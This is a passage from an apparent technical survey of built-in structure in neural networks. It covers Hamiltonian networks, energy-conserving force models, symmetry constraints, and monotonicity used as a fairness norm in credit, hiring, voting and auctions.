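It is natural to conclude that conserving energy makes the predictions better. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, tested this by separating four features that such networks combine:

- They predict rates of change instead of the next state.
- They usually have second-order structure, which means that position changes only through velocity.
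- They conserve their learned energy.
- Their motion is symplectic, so a cluster of nearby states keeps its volume and can't shrink towards a single point.

Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion of chains of springs and pendulums with several links better than plain networks that also predict rates of change, over periods twenty times as long as those in training. But when a Hamiltonian and a plain network had the same prediction error, they violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount, and the violation grew steadily with time for both.

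This is only suggestive, since any model that predicts positions and velocities accurately must also get the energy right. The growth in error over time seems to contradict Kemunto and colleagues, whose Hamiltonian network had a bounded error. The difference probably comes from the systems tested. For a single pendulum, a contour line of the learned energy is a closed loop, so the predicted path keeps returning to states with the same true energy as before. With several links, the states that share one learned energy form a large surface, and the path can wander to parts of it where the learned and true energies differ more and more.

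In their next, more informative experiment, Gruver and colleagues penalised the plain network for every departure from symplectic motion. In the systems they studied, motion is symplectic exactly when some Hamiltonian produces it, so the penalty pushed the network towards Hamiltonian behaviour without changing the kind of output it gave. Even at the penalty's best setting, the benefit was negligible. In systems with more than a couple of moving parts, the networks that came closest to symplectic motion often predicted worse.

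Second-order structure made a much larger difference. A plain network must learn from data that position changes at the rate given by the velocity, which is true by definition. If it learns this imperfectly, the predicted position moves at a speed that doesn't match the predicted velocity. Many Hamiltonian networks avoid the problem by writing H as kinetic energy plus potential energy. For a single mass m this is

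H = p²/2m + V(q)

which gives dq/dt = p/m automatically. Gruver and colleagues built the same definition into a plain network and left it only the acceleration to learn. That closed most of the gap, although the network conserved no energy. Hamiltonian networks without the split did clearly worse than those with it.

Some of the gap remained for pendulums described by their joint angles, because the formula for the energy is much simpler than the formulas for the accelerations and so is easier for a network to learn. The gap disappeared for chains of springs in ordinary coordinates, where the formulas are about equally complicated. In two of three additional systems, a plain network without second-order structure did slightly better than both alternatives. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training.

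Khoo and colleagues' results also suggest that splitting H is useful. They imposed a similar split, into a function of q and a function of p, by adding extra data, by adding a penalty, or by summing the outputs of two separate networks. The extra data required no new observations, because under the split, observations at (q₁, p₁) and (q₂, p₂) also determine the rates at (q₁, p₂) and (q₂, p₁). All three versions beat an ordinary Hamiltonian network, but only the two separate networks guaranteed the split.

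Yet second-order structure can't be the whole explanation. The networks of Greydanus and colleagues and of Kemunto and colleagues output a single unsplit H, so they had no built-in second-order structure, but they still outperformed plain networks that also lacked it. In small systems without friction, deriving the motion from one function seems to help by itself.

### When energy is not conserved

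Standard Hamiltonian networks cannot represent motion with friction. When Gruver and colleagues added drag to their pendulums, these networks fitted the data poorly. Other researchers had extended the design with a term for outside forces, which solved the problem. The plain network with second-order structure did about as well as the extended design, with a fraction of the weights and computation. It fitted the data well because position changes through velocity with or without friction.

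The difference was greatest in simulated walking and hopping robots, whose motors add energy and whose feet hit the ground. The Hamiltonian networks had trouble even fitting the training data and did worse than plain networks on every robot. The plain network with second-order structure did best of the three.

### Forces with and without an energy

Designers of molecular models face a similar choice. A conservative model outputs the potential energy V of an arrangement of atoms, and the program computes each force as the negative slope of V. The formula for kinetic energy is already known, so this amounts to a Hamiltonian network that learns only V. A direct model outputs the three components of each atom's force without differentiating V, which makes it two to three times as fast. Direct models sometimes have lower test errors too. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026)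 suggests this may be because they can fit forces and energies independently.

In both cases the simulation updates positions from velocities, and the network determines only the accelerations. Because both have this second-order structure, comparing them is more informative about conservation than comparing a Hamiltonian network with a plain one.

A simple calculation shows why conservation might matter. Suppose a particle of mass 1 circles a centre at a distance of 1, pulled inward by a force equal to its distance from the centre. Two models of this force make errors of equal size. The first makes the inward force 1% too weak, but its force is still the slope of an energy function. The second gets the inward force right but adds a 1% push in the direction of motion. In the first model, the particle's true energy varies by less than 0.01%. In the second, it grows by about 6% every lap and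 doubles in eleven laps. No energy function has slopes that push a particle forwards all the way around a circle, so a conservative model cannot make the second error.

*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) measured the effect in liquid water. It compared conservative and direct versions of the PET architecture trained on the same data. By the paper's measure of how the forces change with position, only about 0.4% of the direct model's response was incompatible with an energy function. In a simulation of isolated water, that was enough to heat the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), a rate that would bring it from room temperature to its boiling point in about ten picoseconds. ORB, a general-purpose direct model not trained specifically on this water data, heated it ten times as fast. The conservative models kept a stable temperature.

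Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature constant. Under a gentle thermostat, the water was still 13 degrees too hot with the direct PET model and 51 degrees too hot with ORB. A strong thermostat that acts on each atom separately corrected the temperature but slowed the molecules' diffusion about fivefold. The simulation then has to run longer to visit as many arrangements, which cancels the gain in speed. Another thermostat, which adjusts only the total energy of motion, brought ORB's average temperature to within one degree of the correct value, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

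Direct forces do less damage when the aim is only to find a stable arrangement of atoms. On liquid water, with a strict criterion for success, the direct PET model found one in 52% of attempts and the conservative version in 58%. ORB succeeded in only 9% of attempts, while two general-purpose conservative models succeeded in 83% and 88%. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a direct model designed for tasks of this kind and says it is not meant as a general model for simulating motion.

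Energy conservation is also harder to teach than rotation. A designer can rotate a training example, but no transformation of the input expresses that forces come from an energy. For that to be true, moving atom A must change the force on atom B in the same way as moving B changes the force on A. For 30 atoms, which have 90 coordinates, there are 4,005 pairs of these rates of change to compare. Checking them all during training takes too much computation, so direct models learn to conserve energy only approximately, from similar arrangements in the data. They should conserve it better as they become more accurate, since the true forces conserve energy.

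### Direct forces first, conservation afterwards

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti's compromise uses both kinds of force. They first trained a model to predict energies and direct forces, which is fast, and then trained it further on conservative forces, derived from its energy. It became as accurate as a model trained on conservative forces throughout, in about a third of the time. The model can still produce direct forces, so a simulation can use those for most steps and correct them with conservative forces at every eighth step. The results of this mixed simulation were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative one. The mixed simulation took about 20% longer than one using only direct forces, whereas the fully conservative simulation took almost twice as long.

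The 730-million-parameter PET model of 2026 was trained in the same two stages. Bigi and colleagues concluded from that work that direct models often perform worse in use than conservative models with equal or higher test errors, and are best used as a first stage of training or in combination with conservative forces. So the designers built in energy conservation, though they let the model learn rotational symmetry from data.

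*MatCalc* (2026), which presents a tool for calculating and testing material properties, compares direct and conservative models trained on the same data and shows where test errors are misleading. The direct models found stable structures as accurately as the conservative ones, but their errors in stiffness, which depends on how forces change as atoms move, were two to three times as large. For thermal conductivity, the error of the direct version of ORB, measured on a logarithmic scale, was six times that of the conservative version, and another direct model typically predicted about a ninth of the correct value.

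Conservation does not explain every difference between the models. The direct PET model had a higher force error on water than the conservative version, but its forces also depended on a smaller neighbourhood. Each atom contributes to the total energy according to its own surroundings, so differentiating that energy lets the force on an atom depend on its neighbours' neighbours. When Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti extended both versions' reach by adding a third layer, the direct model's error fell from 32.8 to 24.3, while the conservative model's fell only from 20.8 to 18.6. Some of the conservative model's accuracy therefore came from its longer reach. Conservation does account for the stable temperature, since every conservative model they tested had one and every direct model heated up.

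A structured network can succeed for reasons other than the structure it is named after. Gruver and colleagues had to add the Hamiltonian networks' features to a plain network one at a time to find where much of their advantage came from. Likewise, if a network with a built-in norm of fairness or obedience behaves well, we can credit the norm only if an otherwise identical network without it behaves worse.

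## When the built-in structure is wrong for the task

A real pendulum loses energy, but the Hamiltonian network can only compute functions that conserve it, so more training data would not have helped. Sill's constraint helped with corporate bonds, where examples were scarce. Narrowing a hypothesis class can exclude the correct function and can also reduce the number of examples needed to learn, and most constraints have some of both effects.

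### Two kinds of error

Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best function the architecture allows. Estimation error is the extra error that comes from having too few examples to identify that function. A constraint that is true of the task excludes only wrong functions, so it lowers estimation error without raising approximation error. A false constraint also lowers estimation error, but it excludes the right function, which adds approximation error that more data cannot remove.

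Suppose a lender wants to know the default rates in two towns and has equally many records from each. The lender can estimate the two rates separately, or assume that they are equal and make one shared estimate. The typical errors, in percentage points, are:

| Records per town | Separate estimates | Shared estimate, both rates really 20% | Shared estimate, rates really 15% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
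| 10 | 13 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 5.1 |

If the assumption is true, it reduces the error by about 30% however many records there are. If it is false, it still helps with ten records per town, because noise is then a bigger problem than the difference between the towns. Beyond about 32 records per town it does harm, and the error never falls below 5 points. (For symmetries, *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) proves bounds on the gain, including for symmetries that hold only up to some error.)

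### Sixes and nines

We can find a classifier's minimum error rate by counting the examples its built-in structure forces it to get wrong. A printed 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier that is invariant to half-turns must give both the same label. If sixes and nines are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove the general rule. A symmetry divides the inputs into sets whose members it treats as equivalent. An invariant network has to give one answer for a whole set, and the best it can do is to give the set's most common label. Everything in the minority is then an error:

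error ≥ Σ (share of inputs in the set − share with the set's most common label)

In the worked example, two inputs with shares of 30% and 40% are equivalent but have different labels, and the remaining inputs cause no conflict. The error is therefore at least 30%, and a sufficiently flexible network can reach this minimum.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the rule on a network that was invariant to quarter-turns and mirror images. On printed digits, the rule predicted an error rate of at least 10%, because sixes and nines make up a fifth of the digits and the network should get at least half of them wrong. The network got 92.5% of the digits right, slightly more than the supposed maximum of 90%, and an unconstrained network got 96.6%. The invariant network recognised only 63% of the sixes and 76% of the nines. The researchers suspect that it exceeded the predicted maximum because an upside-down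 9 isn't quite a 6 in some fonts.

Handwritten sixes and nines are easier to tell apart, and the network did much better on them. Its biggest loss was on handwritten twos, where its accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 98.6% for the unconstrained network. A handwritten 2 can look like a 5 when flipped. A designer could easily have anticipated the confusion between 6 and 9 but missed the one between 2 and 5.

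The error has a similar floor when the output is a number or an arrow. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, consider a true function f that breaks the symmetry by ε, meaning that f(g·x) and g·f(x) are ε apart for some x and g. An equivariant network's output for g·x must equal g applied to its output for x, so its errors on the two inputs add up to at least ε, and one of them is at least ε/2. In the example of the two towns, ε is 10 points and the floor is 5. The argument also works for monotonic networks. If one customer's true risk is 4 points lower than another's, but the network cannot give that customer a lower score, it is at least 2 points wrong about one of them.

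### Symmetries that lead outside the data

An upside-down 4 isn't a digit, so no example in the data contradicts a network that calls it a 4. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore distinguish three cases. A symmetry is correct for an input and a transformation if the true answer obeys it. It is incorrect if the transformed input occurs in the data with an answer that breaks the symmetry, and extrinsic if the transformed input never occurs in the data. Only incorrect symmetry makes some error unavoidable.

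Building in an extrinsic symmetry often helps. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, gave networks pairs of pictures of three ducks and had them predict which of eight angles the ducks had turned through. Turning the ducks has the same effect as turning the picture only if the camera is directly above them. A tilted camera could never take the turned picture. Even with the tilted camera, networks with the picture symmetry built in did better than ordinary ones, especially when there were few examples. Ordinary networks trained on turned pictures did nearly as well, which suggests that these impossible pictures help a network learn the true symmetry of the scene.

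The researchers then made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the sign of the answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Turning the picture can swap the two ducks, so half of the equivalent pictures now had the opposite answer. This makes no difference for turns of 0 and 180 degrees, which are their own opposites. For the other six angles, an invariant network can be right at most half the time:

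2/8 × 1 + 6/8 × 1/2 = 62.5%

The measured accuracy matched this limit, and the ordinary network did better.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues later showed that extrinsic symmetry can also hurt. For example, if (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) belong to class A and (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1) belong to class B, the sign of the third coordinate separates the classes perfectly. But if a linear classifier must ignore that sign, the points form a square with A at two opposite corners and B at the other two, and no straight line classifies more than three of them correctly. The labels never conflict, because flipping that sign for any point gives a point that isn't in the data, and a more flexible classifier could still solve the task.

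A similar problem arose with a simulated robot that had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of its workspace had different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred. A network with mirror symmetry had to learn which shades meant left, and it succeeded in 71.5% of attempts, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. Wang, Zhu and colleagues leave open how a designer could tell in advance whether an extrinsic symmetry will help or hurt.

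Their theory assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Under distribution shift, an extrinsic symmetry may become correct or incorrect, because the transformed inputs start to appear. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (Michaeli, Maron and Soudry, 2026) compared two networks on three-dimensional shapes that all had a standard orientation. A rotation-equivariant network classified 83.7% correctly, while a version that also received each shape's orientation as an input reached 88.0%, so the symmetry looked like a mistake on the original test set. When the researchers rotated the shapes without updating that input, the equivariant network still classified 83.6% correctly, but the other network's accuracy fell to 14.8%.

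### True constraints that are hard to train

Even when the architecture can represent the right function and the data are enough to identify it, training may not find it. In *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Chatzipantazis and colleagues (2024) count this optimisation error as a third component of the total error.

Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, isolated optimization error. They generated labels with a small equivariant network and trained another network of the same design to reproduce them, so there was no approximation error. They avoided estimation error by training on the exact average loss over all possible inputs instead of a sample. From some starting points, the network still got stuck at a wrong solution.

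The cause is easiest to see in the part of the network that takes three interchangeable inputs. Each of three neurons applies the weight a to its own input and b to the other two. If training makes a and b equal, all three neurons compute the same thing, receive the same corrections, and stay identical. Training therefore can't move from a > b to a < b, and if the right solution is on the other side, the network ends up with a worse one. The exact position of this barrier depends on how the weights are scaled, but it always exists. When Xie and Smidt removed the constraint from a stuck network, it could sometimes escape. In their example, it reached the right solution with its neurons in a different order, so it became symmetric again without being forced to.

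A different training algorithm doesn't remove such traps. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the algorithm can change which solution a network reaches, but not which minima exist.

Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues instead relax the constraint during training and restore it at the end. They add an unconstrained layer to each equivariant one and multiply its output by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of training, then falls back to 0 by the end. The finished network therefore has its original architecture and the full guarantee of equivariance. Penalties keep the extra layers small and nearly symmetric. Without these penalties, the equivariant part comes to depend on the extra layers, and accuracy drops when they are removed.

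Michaeli and colleagues found a method with less overhead. They add to the input a fixed pattern that doesn't turn with the object, and fade it out by the end of training. In a small network for classifying three-dimensional shapes, extra layers raised accuracy from 67.5% to 74.0% but more than quadrupled the number of parameters during training. The fading pattern raised accuracy to 79.6% with almost no overhead. In a stronger network, accuracy stayed at about 88% with either method. So the gain can be large, but mostly for networks that had trained badly without these methods.

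*Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (Manolache, Chamon and Niepert, 2025) automates the schedule by increasing the pressure on each layer as long as its unconstrained part remains. On a simulation of charged particles, a network trained this way on 5,000 examples did as well as one trained the standard way on 9,000.

### Softening the structure for good

If the symmetry is only approximate, the designer can combine a constrained part with an unconstrained one. In *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) make each layer the sum of an equivariant part, which respects the symmetry, and an unconstrained part, which is penalized more heavily. The heavier penalty encourages the network to use the unconstrained part only for what the equivariant part can't fit.

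The example of the two towns shows why this works. The lender can estimate one shared rate plus a difference between the towns, with a penalty on the difference. With ten records per town, the best penalty keeps about a quarter of the observed difference, and the typical error is 9.9 points, slightly lower than the shared estimate's 10.2. With 100 records per town, it keeps three quarters, and the error is 3.7 points, slightly lower than the separate estimates' 4.0. To set the penalty perfectly, the lender would have to know the true difference. Finzi and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated pendulums and other moving bodies. Their network matched the strict network when the symmetry was exact, matched the free network when the symmetry was wrong, and beat both when the symmetry was approximate.

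Results on harder tasks vary. Wang, Walters and Yu soften weight sharing by letting each layer mix several filters in proportions that depend on direction. They tested this on simulated smoke that rises more strongly in some directions than in others. In Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues' comparison on new locations, the error was 1.10 for an ordinary convolutional network, 0.76 for a strictly equivariant one, 0.67 for the softened one and 0.83 for one with residual pathways. Manolache and colleagues predicted the movements of a person running, and a partly equivariant network reduced the error from 35.3 to 23.8. Gravity may explain this improvement, because it makes vertical movement different from horizontal movement.

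Some of the gain from softening a constraint comes from easier training. Michaeli and colleagues tested this on photographs with a network that is almost exactly invariant to shifts, a symmetry that the edges of a photograph break. Accuracy was 70.6% with the strict network, 71.4% when they kept the symmetry-breaking pattern, and 71.1% when they faded it out, so more than half of the gain remained after the return to strict symmetry. On the smoke data, their restored network and the softened one both had an error of 0.58, compared with 0.60 for the strict network. It makes sense to try relaxing the constraint and then restoring it before giving up the guarantee.

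Softening gives up the guarantee of symmetry, because the free part can have any weights and only a penalty restrains it. Manolache and colleagues prove a limit on how far their partly equivariant networks can break the symmetry, but the limit grows quickly with depth. With ten layers and each free part multiplied by 0.01, the violation is at most 22% of the size of the input if no layer magnifies changes. If each layer can double a change, the limit is 107 times the size of the input, which rules out almost nothing. The measured violations were close to zero, but were averaged over a few random rotations.

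### How sure must one be?

An unbreakable rule gets every genuine exception wrong. A soft rule gets some ordinary cases wrong, because the system sometimes breaks the rule when it shouldn't. So the hard version is better if

rate of exceptions × cost of each < rate of violations × cost of each

Suppose a wrongful violation is 100 times as bad as a mishandled exception, and the soft system commits one violation in every 100,000 cases. The hard rule is then worth having only if fewer than one case in 1,000 is an exception. If attackers search for violations, as malware writers do, and raise the violation rate to one in 1,000, the hard rule is better even if almost a tenth of all cases are exceptions. A designer therefore doesn't need to be certain that the rule has no exceptions, and how much confidence is enough depends heavily on whether anyone is trying to break the rule.

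Data can supply part of that confidence. If a rule holds in all of 3,000 cases drawn at random from real use, its rate of exceptions is very probably below one in 1,000. Manolache and colleagues' training method can also show that a rule doesn't fit. With the running data, the factors on the free parts kept oscillating around zero instead of settling there, a sign that the data didn't follow the symmetry exactly.

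An exact symmetry can be hard to narrow when exceptions turn up. A designer who wants a network to distinguish a 6 from a 9 might build in invariance only to 20-degree rotations. But nine of those rotations make a half-turn, which turns a 6 into a 9, so the network must still give both digits the same answer.

A sample can't include future cases, so the designer needs some other reason to believe that a built-in rule will hold for them. A chemist has one for rotations, because the laws of physics are the same in every orientation, but a lender who assumes that two towns have the same default rate has no such reason.

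## Social norms that can be written as a shape or a symmetry

Wang and Gupta, who built the credit model that cannot favour late payers, argue that monotonicity can express many decisions about how to treat people. Some norms from voting theory and economics can also be built into a network's structure, such as treating all voters alike or giving bidders no reason to lie.

### Two norms and one inequality

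Wang and Gupta's two norms are "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate". Both require a score to be monotonic in one chosen input, which is a merit such as a grade average for the first norm and a hardship such as a school's poverty level for the second. Their other examples include fines that never decrease the longer a car is illegally parked, pay that never falls as hours worked increase, and emergency rooms that give priority to whoever has waited longer.

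Their neural network for predicting who would pass the bar exam broke the first norm. Among students with an admission test score of 15, it ranked some with a grade average of 2.7 above others with 3.5. Among students with an average of 2.5, it ranked a test score of 10 above one of 15. This happened partly because few students had such combinations, but Wang and Gupta point out that plentiful and accurate data could produce the same fault. If a large university gave every student a 2.7, and its students usually passed, then a 2.7 would be a good sign, but the norm would still forbid a model from ranking it above a 3.5.

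They tested the constraint on law students, on the Taiwanese credit card users, and on 619,327 projects for which American teachers had sought donations. The projects model predicted which ones the donation website would class as "exciting". The constraints stopped it from giving a lower score to a project because the school was poorer or because the project reached more students. All the constrained models were additive, and so were the unconstrained models in this table:

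| Data | Inputs | Constrained inputs | Test result without constraint | Test result with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 2 | 2 | 94.89% accuracy | 94.97% |
| Credit cards | 2 | 1 | 81.55% accuracy | 81.60% |
| Credit cards | 24 | 6 | 82.02% accuracy | 80.86% |
| School projects | 2 | 2 | 0.517 AUC | 0.518 |
| School projects | 28 | 2 | 0.746 AUC | 0.746 |

Several of these comparisons could hardly have shown a drop in performance. Since 94.86% of the law students passed the bar, a model that predicted success for everyone would have done about as well as any in the table. An AUC of 0.517 is barely better than guessing. The last row is the best evidence that the norm can be imposed with little loss of performance, although it constrains only two of the 28 inputs.

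The drop in the 24-input credit model, which Wang and Gupta attributed to chance, was probably at least partly real. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tested constraints on the same Taiwanese data with three programs that combine many small decision trees. The constraints lowered AUC by between 0.8% and 1.2%, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. On a set of more than 800,000 loans, AUC fell by 0.1% or less. It fell most on data about Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 inputs. AUC dropped by 2.0% to 2.9% there, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by about 13%. With so many constraints and about 7,000 training examples, some of the constraints may well have been false.

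A norm can also prevent a lender from using some inputs. Tan notes that credit analysts like to use the trend in a customer's balance, which is not monotonic in the balances. Raising an early month's balance makes the upward trend less steep, so a score that rises with the trend would fall.

Lower test accuracy isn't always a loss, however. Wang and Gupta imagine a model trained on past reviewers' résumé scores, where some reviewers marked down older candidates. A model that never penalises experience won't copy this discrimination, so its scores will match the reviewers' less often and its measured accuracy will fall.

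### A rule about treatment

Wang and Gupta call their constraints deontological. Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it follows a rule, while consequentialist ethics judges it by its results. They class most fairness criteria in machine learning, such as demographic parity, as consequentialist because they concern results for whole groups. A monotonicity constraint instead limits how the model may respond to each person's record, regardless of the group results.

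A model can satisfy a group fairness criterion while treating individuals absurdly. In one example, men and women have the same distribution of heights, and a sports team accepts all men above the median height and all women below it. The team accepts half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity perfectly. Yet it rejects tall women while accepting men of the same height, and does the reverse for short people.

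### Right in every comparison, wrong on average

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a scholarship model follows the norm of favouring the less fortunate, and always gives an applicant from a poorer school ten points more than one from a richer school with the same grades:

| | Richer schools | Poorer schools |
|---|---|---|
| Score with low grades | 20 | 30 |
| Score with high grades | 70 | 80 |
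| Share of applicants with high grades | 80% | 20% |
| Average score | 60 | 40 |

The average for richer schools is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 60, and for poorer schools it is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40. The model gives poorer applicants higher scores than richer applicants with the same grades, but the poorer group still averages 20 points less. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. It happens here because a much larger share of the richer applicants have high grades.

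Wang and Gupta prove a limit on how large the reversal can be. If j is the richer group and k the poorer one, and no score is negative, then

E[f | j] ≤ C · E[f | k]

where E[f | j] is group j's average score. To find C, divide the share of group j that has a given set of other inputs by the share of group k that has it, and take the largest such ratio. In the example, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for low grades and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for high grades, so C is 4. The richer group's average can be at most four times the poorer group's.

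The first step of the proof is to give the richer applicants the scores that poorer applicants with the same grades would get. The norm prevents this from lowering the richer group's average, and here the average rises from 60 to 70. The second step uses the fact that, at each level of grades, the richer group's share is at most four times the poorer group's, so the richer group's average under these scores is at most 4 × 40 = 160.

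The actual average of 60 is far below that limit, but another model could reach it. If everyone with low grades scored 0 and everyone with high grades scored 70, the norm would still hold, since it allows ties. The averages would be 56 and 14, a ratio of exactly four.

The bound weakens as the model uses more inputs. If participation in clubs differed between the groups as much as grades do, and was independent of grades within each group, C would rise to 4 × 4 = 16. If some combination of inputs occurred only among richer applicants, there would be no bound at all. Wang and Gupta suspect this effect in their results for school projects. In the two-input model, the constraints reduced the largest advantage of a richer group in acceptance rates from 0.70 percentage points to 0.02. In the 28-input model, they reduced it only from 0.75 to 0.26. (Both gaps were small to begin with.)

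They also prove that replacing a trained model with the nearest monotonic one cannot worsen the gap in average scores between the richest and poorest groups, but it can worsen the gap between two groups in the middle.

Penalizing a model for putting random pairs of people in the wrong order doesn't enforce the individual rule either. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) tried this penalty on models that several parties train together without sharing their data. On records of criminal defendants, the rate at which the models violated monotonicity was 86.9% without the penalty, 57.3% with a light penalty and 97% with a heavy one. On heart disease data, the rates were 50.1%, 32.6% and 87%. Two random people differ in many inputs, so a model can put them in the right order and still respond the wrong way to the input the rule covers.

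### When all else is never equal

Suppose a hiring model must never penalise experience, and its score is

2 × (years of experience) − 3 × (years since graduation)

The score rises with experience, so the model satisfies the rule. But each year of work also puts a candidate a year further from graduation, and the net effect lowers the score by one point. The model still marks down older candidates, but through a different input. Wang and Gupta acknowledge this weakness and say the method is completely effective only if the designer identifies and constrains every relevant input.

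*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) warns that "a monotonicity guarantee is not a fairness guarantee". The constraint fixes the direction of an input's effect, but the model can still make more mistakes for one group than for another.

Some norms that sound alike are incompatible. *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (Cole and Williamson, 2019) identifies two grounds on which a rejected applicant could reasonably resent a decision. The first is that the applicant would have got a better result by performing worse, which Wang and Gupta's first norm also rules out. The second is that the applicant would have got a better result as a member of another group. Ruling out the second complaint requires a score that does not depend on group membership. If poverty counts as a group, this conflicts with favouring the less fortunate, because a richer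 applicant could complain that an otherwise identical poorer applicant gets ten points more. An architecture can enforce either norm, but someone has to choose between them.

### Comparing one offence with another

Ordinary monotonicity requires that an extra offence never lower a risk score, but not that a serious offence count for more than a minor one. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, study rules that compare two inputs. An extra felony should add at least as much to a predicted risk of reoffending as an extra misdemeanour, since otherwise the score could give someone a reason to commit the worse crime. A recent missed payment should count for at least as much as an old one. They would enforce this even where the data suggest the opposite, because they regard forgiveness as morally important.

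Data often break such rules by chance. Chen and Zhang repeatedly generated 10,000 records from a curve that always rose but gradually flattened, and added noise. They checked whether the average outcome rose at every step from zero to four events. The average failed to rise at one or more steps in 1.8% of trials with the steepest curve they tried and in 21.6% with the flattest. Data on criminal records and missed payments are especially prone to this, because few people have many of them.

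Their models add together one curve for each input, with each curve computed by a small neural network. Chen and Ye had introduced this design for credit scoring in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022). Training increases the penalty on slopes that go in the wrong direction until none remain. Because each curve depends on a single input, a program can check its slope over that input's whole range.

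But they enforce only a weak form of the rule, which compares an extra felony with an extra misdemeanour only for someone who has equally many of each. The faulty lending model from Chen and Ye's invented example can satisfy this weak form, because it counts a short delay more heavily than a long one only when the customer already has a long one. When Chen and Ye fitted a monotonic additive model to real credit records, it broke the stronger rule, which applies whatever the counts, in the same way for customers with more than one late payment. They fixed this by letting one network process the related inputs together, with no significant loss of accuracy.

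### Testing the norm on résumés

All these constraints need a named input whose values have an order, such as months, grades or a count of offences. Wang and Gupta say that their method doesn't apply directly to addresses, photos or voice recordings. In a photo, for example, a brighter pixel doesn't represent greater merit or hardship. Text has the same problem, because adding a line about a new skill improves a résumé but doesn't necessarily increase any particular number in the model's input.

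Researchers can still test whether a language model follows the norm by editing a résumé and comparing the results. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and one to three more. The models could pick a candidate or decline to choose. When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better one in 83% of pairs from one set and 90% from another. It declined to choose in 90% of all its failures and picked the weaker candidate in the other 10%. A small Llama model picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its failures.

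*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four newer models and found that the result depended on how the question was asked. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave a suitable résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing and rose to 81.2 when three desirable ones were added. When asked only for a decision, the model shortlisted every version, which the norm allows. When shown two résumés side by side, two of the four models picked the stronger one less than half the time if it came first.

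### Votes without names

Anonymity and neutrality, two well-known norms in voting theory, can be written as symmetries. *Learning to Elect* (2021) defines anonymity as treating all voters equally and neutrality as treating all candidates equally. Under anonymity, the result is invariant to reordering the voters, so it stays the same if two voters exchange ballots. Under neutrality, the result is equivariant to renaming the candidates, so if every voter swaps two candidates' names on the ballot, the result swaps them too.

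A simple learned voting rule has both properties. Each first place earns a candidate *a* points, each second place *b* and each third place *c*, and the candidate with the highest total over all ballots wins. Whatever values training gives *a*, *b* and *c*, the total doesn't depend on the order of the ballots, and the same three values apply to every candidate.

Two voting rules can both be anonymous and neutral and still pick different winners. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If first, second and third place earn 1, 0 and 0 points, A wins by three points to two. If they earn 2, 1 and 0 points, B wins by seven points to A's six.

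Anonymity and neutrality do rule out some results. If one voter ranks A over B and another ranks B over A, swapping the candidates' names produces the same two ballots in the other order. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same, while neutrality requires A and B to trade places in it. A rule that always names a single winner cannot satisfy both requirements, so the network has to declare a tie or give each candidate an equal chance.

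An ordinary network that takes all the ballots as one long list is neither anonymous nor neutral, and it works only for a fixed number of voters and candidates. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) instead represents voters and candidates as points in a graph and applies the same operations to every voter and to every candidate. It proves that any such network is anonymous and neutral. In *Learning to Elect*, networks that ignore the order of the voters also learned rules that scored higher than classical voting rules on the chosen measure of voter welfare.

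Averaging an ordinary network's outputs over all reorderings of its inputs can make it symmetric, just as averaging over rotations can. But eight voters can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) averaged over a sample of those orders. This sometimes made the network worse at satisfying other voting principles than averaging over the candidates' names alone.

Auctions have the same symmetries. *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design* (Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues, 2020) examined an ordinary network that had learned to sell five items to four bidders. Relabelling the bidders and items without changing any bid usually made the revenue vary by between 3.8% and 15% of the estimated best revenue, even though the network had trained on 500,000 examples. Bidders who cooperated could exploit this by choosing who registered first.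 In an equivariant network, the labels make no difference. This need not reduce the seller's revenue, because when the bidders come from the same population and the items are interchangeable before anyone bids, at least one auction with the highest possible revenue is symmetric.

### A menu that makes lying pointless

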